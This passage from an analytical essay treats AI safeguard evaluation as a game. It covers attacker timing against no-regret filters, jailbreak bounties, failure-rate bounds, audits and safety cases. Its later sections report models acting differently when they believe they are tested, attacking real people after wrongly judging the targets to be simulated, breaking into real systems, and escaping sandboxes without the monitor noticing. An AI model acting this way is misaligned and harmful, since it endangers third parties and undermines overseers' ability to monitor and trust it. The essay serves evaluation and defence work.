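How much the difference matters depends on how the developer releases the safeguard. For a hosted filter that keeps updating, average performance over time is useful because it includes the failures that users and attackers saw. If the filter ships with downloadable weights, attackers face only the last checkpoint, and a good average during training doesn't guarantee that this checkpoint performs well.

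### An attacker who plans around the updates

If a safeguard updates by a known rule, the order of commitment also reverses, because the attacker can choose a pattern of attacks first and let the safeguard respond to it.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) describe a 2019 result by Deng, Schneider and Sivan on how much such an attacker can gain against mean-based learners. These are a large class of algorithms, including Hedge, that nearly always play whichever action has the best record so far. If the learner has more than two actions, then in some games an attacker who varies its play over time gets strictly more than its Stackelberg payoff, the most it could get by committing to fixed probabilities for its actions. This happens because the learner still relies on earlier rounds, so it responds poorly to the current ones.

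Here is an example with invented numbers. Each entry gives the defender's loss, then the attacker's gain. These differ because the two sides don't value outcomes the same way.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Attack 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

An attacker limited to fixed odds can gain at most 0.5 per round, by using attack 1 very slightly more than half the time so that filter C is the defender's best response. Now suppose that the attacker sends attack 1 for 5,000 rounds and attack 2 for the next 5,000. A defender who uses the filter with the best record does roughly this:

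| Rounds | Attack | Filter used | Defender's loss | Attacker's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5,000 | 1 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5,001–6,000 | 2 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 6,001–10,000 | 2 | C | 0.5 | 1 |

The attacker averages 0.7. Filter B would have stopped attack 2 completely, but the defender avoids it until the very end because of its poor record in the first half. The defender still has no regret, because its average loss is 0.5 and no single filter would have done better over the whole period.

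Swap regret exposes the mistake. Instead of comparing the defender with one fixed rule, it allows a separate replacement for each rule the defender used:

$$\frac{1}{T}\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[L(x_t,y_t)-L(\phi(x_t),y_t)\right],$$

where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to every rule. In the 4,000 rounds with filter C, filter B would have saved the defender 0.5 each time. The swap regret is therefore 0.2, even though the ordinary regret is zero. With only two rules this gap can't persist, because replacing one of them with the other is the same as using the other throughout. This explains why the result requires more than two actions.

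Deng, Schneider and Sivan also proved that against a learner with no swap regret, the attacker can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff. We can see why by sorting the rounds by the filter in use. Within each group, the filter must be close to a best response to the average mix of attacks, because otherwise the learner would have done better by swapping it for another filter. The attacker therefore gains no more in any group than it could have gained by committing to that group's mix. The same sorting explains why play converges to correlated equilibrium when every player has vanishing swap regret, since in a correlated equilibrium no player can gain by replacing any recommended action with another.

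This protection takes more rounds to achieve. A well-known construction runs one copy of Hedge for each rule. With 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, its swap regret is at most about 0.15, which is ten times the bound on ordinary regret. Lowering the swap regret bound to 0.015 would take a million rounds.

If the game is zero-sum, a developer has little reason to worry about the attacker's timing, because a no-regret defender loses at most the value of the game plus its regret, whatever schedule the attacker follows. Finding the best schedule is also intractable in general, as *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) continues this line of work. But an attacker doesn't need the best schedule, and the one in the example is simple. An attacker may not need clever timing either, since *Rapid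 Poison* describes ways to corrupt the examples from which a rapid-response filter learns.

### A correlated equilibrium with no failures, until the signal is gone

Correlated equilibrium looks attractive for safety training because a shared signal can produce much better outcomes than any Nash equilibrium. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) quantify this with a traffic-light example in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*. The light prevents crashes and keeps both drivers from waiting at once. Without it, in the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so they crash once in 121 times and both wait 100 times in 121.

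Now take the two attacks and two matching patches again. Suppose that the training attacker earns the same reward for either attack, perhaps because the reward is for variety and correct format instead of success. A coin toss visible to both models could then coordinate them:

| Coin | Attack | Patch | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 1 | 1 | Blocked |
| Tails | 2 | 2 | Blocked |

The defender does best by obeying the coin, and the attacker gains nothing by disobeying it, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and no attack in it ever succeeds. After release, though, an outside attacker doesn't see the coin or care what it recommends. It can send attack 1 every time and succeed whenever the coin has selected patch 2, which is half the time.

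If the training attacker gained anything from success, this would no longer be an equilibrium, because on heads the attacker would know that patch 1 was in place and send attack 2. In the only correlated equilibrium left, both sides would choose independently at even odds, and half of the attacks would succeed in training as well. The released safeguard is equally safe in both equilibria, because the defender uses each patch half the time in either one. But the failure rate in the training logs is zero with the indifferent attacker and 50% with the one that gains from success.

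Training can supply a signal like this coin by accident. The attacker and defender may see the same seed prompt, or share weights, as in Self-RedTeam. The date can also act as a signal. If the attacker favours a different style of attack each week and the defender is always tuned to that week's style, the defender will do very well in the training logs, but an outsider who tries last month's style may succeed. A developer can check for this by running each saved defender against attackers from other stages of training or, better, against an attacker that had no part in the training.

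The traffic light works because both drivers want to avoid a crash, whereas someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot wants its safeguard to fail. Marris and colleagues also point out that, outside two-player games with opposed payoffs, equilibrium guarantees hold only if everyone plays the same equilibrium. A developer cannot make outside attackers do that.

### Several attackers in training

Correlated equilibrium is more useful where the developer controls all the players. Suppose the developer trains a defender against several attacker models, for example ones that look for dangerous chemistry, private data and needless refusals. The attackers' payoffs are not simply the defender's losses, so Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute because their conditions are linear inequalities. No-regret play also approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria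 with any number of players.

Marris and colleagues built a training method called JPSRO on this idea. Like the Red Teaming Game, it keeps a growing population of strategies for each player and a payoff table, but new strategies respond to a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the table. Each player needs only one response to the others' overall mix for a coarse correlated equilibrium, but a full correlated equilibrium requires a response for each strategy the mediator might recommend. Training stops when no response would improve a player's payoff.

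The method provably converges, because a game with finitely many deterministic strategies eventually runs out of new ones that help. In the worst case, this takes exponential time. The table usually has more than one equilibrium, so Marris and colleagues choose the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

The experiments used small games with exact best responses. In three-player Kuhn poker, several versions of the method reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. In a trading game where both players share a payoff, every version that used a valid coarse correlated equilibrium found the best outcome, while traditional ways of choosing the mix of strategies failed to find it. In a bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff, the method reached the highest possible total payoff.

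Language models would be a much harder test because their best responses are only approximate and the payoff table must cover every combination of strategies. With one defender and three attackers, each with 20 saved versions, the table has 160,000 entries. A high total payoff is also the wrong goal if part of it goes to attackers. The method is probably best used to decide which attackers a defender should practise against. The developer would then have to freeze the defender and test it without the shared signal.

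### Rating models with an equilibrium

Ratings are an even better fit, because the evaluator computes the whole equilibrium and nobody has to follow it. On public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and choose between two models' answers, and the leaderboard scores the models from these choices using the Elo system from chess. Elo scores reflect average performance, so anyone can move the ranking by submitting many similar prompts.

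Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat rating as a game with three players. Two of them each choose a model, and the third chooses a prompt and earns more when the two models' answers differ more in quality. A model's rating is what a player would gain or lose by switching to it from the equilibrium. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added extra copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. It had fallen far in the Elo ranking after 250 copies, but was still first in the equilibrium rankings after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place is little evidence that it is the best model. However, the equilibrium rankings are mathematically guaranteed to resist exact copies, because a copy gives the prompt player no new option. The guarantee doesn't cover near-copies, although the rankings changed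 only gradually when the researchers added some.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, get the same protection from coarse correlated equilibrium without picking a single equilibrium. Their method looks for an equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving. It solves a linear program to make the largest gain from any deviation as small as possible, fixes the gains that can go no lower, and repeats this for the rest. On August 2024 data from the 18 LiveBench tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first under this method. Each was strong on different tasks, so an overall winner would have depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark happened to include.

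Collections of jailbreaks contain many near-duplicates, so a rating like this could help a developer compare safeguards without first deciding how many versions of each attack to count. But it would be a bad way to judge whether any safeguard is safe, because the prompt player gains nothing from a prompt on which all models do equally well or equally badly. A jailbreak that defeated every safeguard being compared would therefore not affect the ratings.

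## What an evaluator can check

Ratings compare safeguards with one another, but someone approving a release needs to know whether a particular safeguard meets its guarantee. The solution concept determines what that guarantee is.

| Case | Concept | Promise after release | Main assumptions | What would refute it | What could confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers | Minimax | Accuracy stays above a stated level under any perturbation in the threat set | Attackers stay inside the threat set | An attack inside the set that pushes accuracy lower | A certificate, for small perturbations |
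| Go programs | Minimax, which is also Nash here | No opponent wins more than half of its games | Self-play reaches the equilibrium | An opponent that keeps winning more than half | A proof, which nobody has for a whole game |
| Self-RedTeam | Nash | The average reward is at least zero on every prompt | Training reaches equilibrium, the judge is right, refusing is always allowed | One prompt with a negative average | A check of every prompt |
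| MAGIC | Subgame-perfect | No harmful response to any prompt, however often someone retries | A best response to every prompt, a correct judge | One harmful response | A check of every prompt and response |
| AdvGame | Nash, not zero-sum | Harmful responses are rare wherever the judge clearly prefers safe ones | The model can tell what the original request was | A prompt that draws them more often than the formula allows | Computed response probabilities, one prompt at a time |
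| Maze-solving agents | Minimax regret | Close to the best possible return in every level | The adversary can build any level that will occur, and the reward is right | One solvable level where the agent falls far short | Exact solutions for a complete list of levels |
| Prover-verifier games | Stackelberg, verifier first | No prover gets a wrong answer accepted | Training can find a complete and sound verifier | One false proof that the verifier accepts | A proof that a hand-written verifier is sound |
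| Debate | Stackelberg, prover first | A stated share of answers is right | Stable arguments, reliable human judgments, a strong estimator | Too many errors on questions with known answers | The prover's payoff, if the estimator is close to a best response |
| Safeguards updated after attacks | No-regret | Average loss is close to that of the best listed rule | The developer can score every rule in every round | Logs with more regret than the bound allows | The same logs |

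An evaluator can use ordinary records to check whether the guarantee in the last row holds, because it concerns an average over rounds that have already happened. Most of the other guarantees cover every prompt, every opponent or every level, and an evaluator can see only a tiny sample of those.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

One harmful response refutes MAGIC's promise. A million harmless ones don't prove it, because the next prompt might be the one that works. (The refutation does need a correct verdict and an attack that the promise covers. A claim with a number in it, such as a failure rate below 1%, takes more than one failure to refute.)

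Clean tests do support a weaker claim. Suppose testers draw $n$ attacks independently from some source and none succeeds. If the failure rate on attacks from that source is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls below 5% once

$$p > 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

An evaluator who runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because at any higher rate, 3,000 tests would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

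A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. If a popular chatbot received ten million such prompts a day, the test result would be compatible with 10,000 harmful responses daily.

The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 basic attacks, and the rewordings of each attack all succeed or fail together, the evaluator has in effect run 30 tests and the bound is about 10%. Even with independent tests, a judge that misses half of all harmful responses, at random, doubles the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the judge misses every harmful response in a certain language, the tests give no bound for that language.

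The biggest limitation is that the bound covers only the source the testers sampled from. A phrase might unlock the model every time but appear in only one test prompt in a million. The 3,000 tests would have a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker who learned the phrase would succeed on every attempt, even though the 0.1% figure was correct for the attacks the testers were sampling.

### Reading regret from the logs

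Evaluators can measure some quantities in the table without testing every case. A trained opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability, as it did for KataGo, and a certificate gives a minimum accuracy for an image classifier. A debate's average payoff is easy to record, but it is weak evidence if the estimator is poor.

Regret against a list of rules is the most straightforward to check, because the developer can replay the logged prompts through every rule. But the comparison holds the attacks fixed, and attackers react to the safeguard they face. Suppose rule A was live for a year, and attackers kept rewriting their prompts until they got past it. Rule B might block nearly all of those prompts only because nobody had been trying to get past rule B. The developer would then measure high regret for rule A, but after a switch to rule B, attackers could find a way past it within a week.

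The logs also have to contain the failures, and somebody has to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard that can be. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought internet access was possible, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also had access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

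The second scan was much broader and recovered all four known incidents, but by the same arithmetic as before, this rules out only a miss rate above 53% at 95% confidence. A developer could get a better estimate by planting a few hundred artificial incidents in the logs and counting how many the scan finds.

### Paying people to break a safeguard

Random sampling imitates an attacker poorly, so developers also pay people to search for failures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind at Anthropic. The safeguard being tested was a set of classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Their training examples came from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called the constitution.

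Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than one-off successes because a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent about 4,720 hours by the central estimate and more than 3,000 by a cautious one.

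Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the graders required about the same detail, the best attempt produced six. The classifiers had worked in one case that first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier flagged the response. It makes little difference to a user whether the classifiers or the software around them failed, so the test was more informative because it covered the whole system.

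The tested prototype also refused many more harmless requests than Anthropic wanted. The version that Sharma and colleagues considered practical raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Their evidence for that version came from automated tests, in which it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts. The 3,000 hours of human testing are therefore evidence about a stricter system than a developer would want to run.

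*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how many high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found in later versions. A vulnerability was high-risk if the attack drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
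| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The system in the first row has the older design. Four of its 13 vulnerabilities could be used to get answers to all eight questions at that level of detail, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. So a design that had withstood thousands of hours in one bounty was broken in another, although the classifiers and rules differed.

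Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the second system is more robust than the first, with less than half as many vulnerabilities per query. That may well be true, but the vulnerability counts, 13 and 2, are small. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, the second would have had two or fewer of the 15 about one time in four. Queries by the same person also aren't independent, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

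The final system, which adds a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activations, did best. In over 1,700 hours, no one found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's, and it flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If testers found such attacks at a steady rate, 1,700 hours without one would imply, at 95% confidence, that similar testers would find at most about one per 570 hours of work.

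The last qualification matters because experts working outside the bounty programme found a fully detailed universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, though no participant did. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Published defences have done even worse against tailored attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences they re-tested.

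### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. If that chance is one in 10,000, the model will almost certainly pass a single test, but the estimate still gives the evaluator a measure of the risk.

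This simplified example uses invented figures. Out of 10,000 test queries, 100 have an elicitation probability above 0.01%, ten are above 0.1%, and one is above 1%. A test with one response per query would most likely find no failures. Each tenfold rise in the probability makes such queries ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, one query in 100,000 is above 10%, and the model would receive about ten of those in a million queries.

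Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability that will occur after release, the share of queries above a given threshold, and the overall risk. Their forecasts of the share of queries were good in every setting they tried, even for thresholds that no query had reached in the test. The results depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated the most extreme queries and so severely underestimated how often they would occur. For this part of the work, they measured the probability of telltale keywords instead of complete harmful answers, because the probability of a complete answer is usually tiny.

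The forecast improves on counting failures, and it suits accidental misuse by many ordinary users. It helps less against a deliberate attacker, because it extends a pattern found in one population of queries, and someone searching for a jailbreak is trying to find queries outside that population.

### How many combinations are there to test?

Attackers can disguise a request in many ways and combine the disguises. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, work out what this does to the equilibrium. The attacker has some intent and hides it with $k$ skills, such as role-play or metaphor. The defender divides a fixed amount of effort $c$ among pairs of intents and skill combinations, where one unit of effort blocks one pair completely. If effort on one combination does nothing for any other, the attacker's success rate in equilibrium is

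$$J^*=1-\frac{c}{|\mathcal{S}^{(k)}|}\max_i p(i),$$

where $|\mathcal{S}^{(k)}|$ is the number of combinations (assumed to be at least $c$) and $p(i)$ is how common intent $i$ is. The formula follows from the attacker's ability to choose the weakest combination. Protecting an intent to any degree means protecting it equally against all combinations, so the effort gets spread very thin.

With five equally common intents, 20 skills and ten units of effort, attacks that use one skill at a time have 20 possible skill combinations and succeed 90% of the time. Using three skills at a time raises the number of combinations to 1,140 and the success rate to 99.8%. An evaluator would then need 5,700 tests instead of 100 to cover every pairing of an intent with a skill combination, and more skills would quickly make this infeasible.

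That bleak result comes almost entirely from the assumption that nothing learned about one combination helps with another. Wu and colleagues' general formula allows for transfer between combinations. If transfer were perfect, five units of effort would block everything in this example, however many skills there were. Real safeguards lie between these extremes. For example, Peng and colleagues' rapid-response filter stopped most variants it had never trained on. Wu and colleagues also note that adding disguises can make the model's answer less useful to the attacker.

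An evaluator learns more by measuring whether robustness transfers to new attacks than by testing a list of known ones. An evaluator can start by keeping some combinations of attack techniques out of training and testing the model on those, provided the person who chooses them is trying to find combinations that defeat it.

### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Evaluators can't examine everything, so they have to choose where to look. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose treating this choice as a Stackelberg security game, the kind of model that Korzhyk and colleagues studied for airports. The auditor commits to a randomised inspection policy, and the attacker chooses a target after seeing the policy but without knowing which inspections were drawn.

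Suppose an audit team can examine one of three areas before release, and an audit finds every flaw. An attacker who exploits an unaudited area does an expected 6 units of harm in medicine, 3 in coding and 1 in law. These numbers are invented.

| Audit policy | Medicine | Coding | Law | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always medicine | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Each area equally often | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 4 |
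| In proportion to harm (60%, 30%, 10%) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Medicine 2/3, coding 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last policy is the best commitment. It never audits law because attacking law, even unaudited, is worth less to the attacker than attacking either of the other two targets.

Kim and colleagues would use the same approach to check human feedback for sabotage during training and to decide which model should handle which task. They concede that attackers can usually see only part of an audit policy, but defend the assumption of an observant attacker as cautious. They do not test the proposal experimentally, and they list where the payoffs should come from as an open problem. Past incidents are too rare for an auditor to work out from them whether the payoff for medicine should be 6 or 60.

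They also let the "attacker" stand for accidental failures. The model seems less apt here, because accidental flaws don't move to wherever the auditor isn't looking. If a flaw is equally likely to turn up in each of the three areas, always auditing medicine leaves an average harm of 1.33, while the supposedly optimal mix leaves 1.67. An auditor should randomise against people who adapt, and otherwise audit wherever that removes the most expected harm.

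### When the model can tell that it is a test

A random audit works only if the audited party doesn't know when one is taking place. Kim and colleagues were thinking mainly of people and institutions, but the condition applies to models too, and it fails if a model can recognise tests.

Nothing about the deployed model has to change for this to matter. The weights are the same in testing and in use, and so is the complete strategy. But if tests look different from real work, they sample one part of that strategy and users rely on another. Let $q$ be the chance that the model takes a test for a test, and $f$ the chance that it takes real use for a test. Let $h_T$ be its failure rate when it believes it is in a test and $h_R$ its failure rate when it believes the situation is real. Then

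$$\text{failure rate in use}-\text{failure rate in tests}=(q-f)(h_R-h_T).$$

The difference disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if its belief about which it is in doesn't affect its behaviour, but otherwise it can be large. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 120 of them are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no bound.

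This can happen without an intention to deceive if a model has learned to be careful with the kind of prompt that developers use in training, which is often the kind they use in tests.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some indication of how close current models are to this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is not an estimate of $q$ in the calculation above, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. But 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

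Anthropic looked inside its own model for evidence that a belief about being tested affected its behaviour. A reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of automated audits and linked such a belief to a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with between 32% and 36% for three slightly older models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous author cheema (2026), points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or even the direction of the belief's effect on those choices. Readers therefore have some information about $q$ in the formula but almost none about $h_R-h_T$, so they can't tell how far to discount the test results.

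Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly.

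Here $h_T$ was high and $f$ was above zero, a combination that also causes real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This widens the asymmetry between failures and successes, because an evaluator has to discount a clean test if the model may have recognised it but can't dismiss a failure on the same grounds.

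### What partial checks can still support

Testing is still useful, because a developer seldom needs to show that a model never fails. It may be enough to show that breaking a safeguard takes skilled people many hours. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A delay of several hours won't stop a determined group, but it will stop many people who act on impulse, and a developer can also use monitoring that bans accounts after repeated attempts.

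The same reply partly works for misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case into separate claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment that testers have missed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from many kinds of misalignment. No single claim has to be certain for the overall risk to be low. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and such a model would have a 10% chance of being able to get past the safeguards, the chance of both is 0.5%.

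That multiplication is valid only if the 10% is already conditional on misalignment. A model that recognises tests might hide both its aims and its abilities, so both checks may fail in the same cases. If a model that had fooled the alignment tests had a 60% chance of getting past the safeguards, the risk would be 3%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

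METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments of this kind. In March, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since the model might have recognised them as tests. In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again thought that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher.

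In its October review, METR checked an argument rather than a model, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also has to be made again for each new model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model, without writing down any working. A monitor that reads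 a model's written reasoning would see none of that work.

In another test, AISI asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A developer with a well-built sandbox can therefore still make a bounded claim about it, as long as the developer tested the model that the sandbox will contain, not an earlier one.
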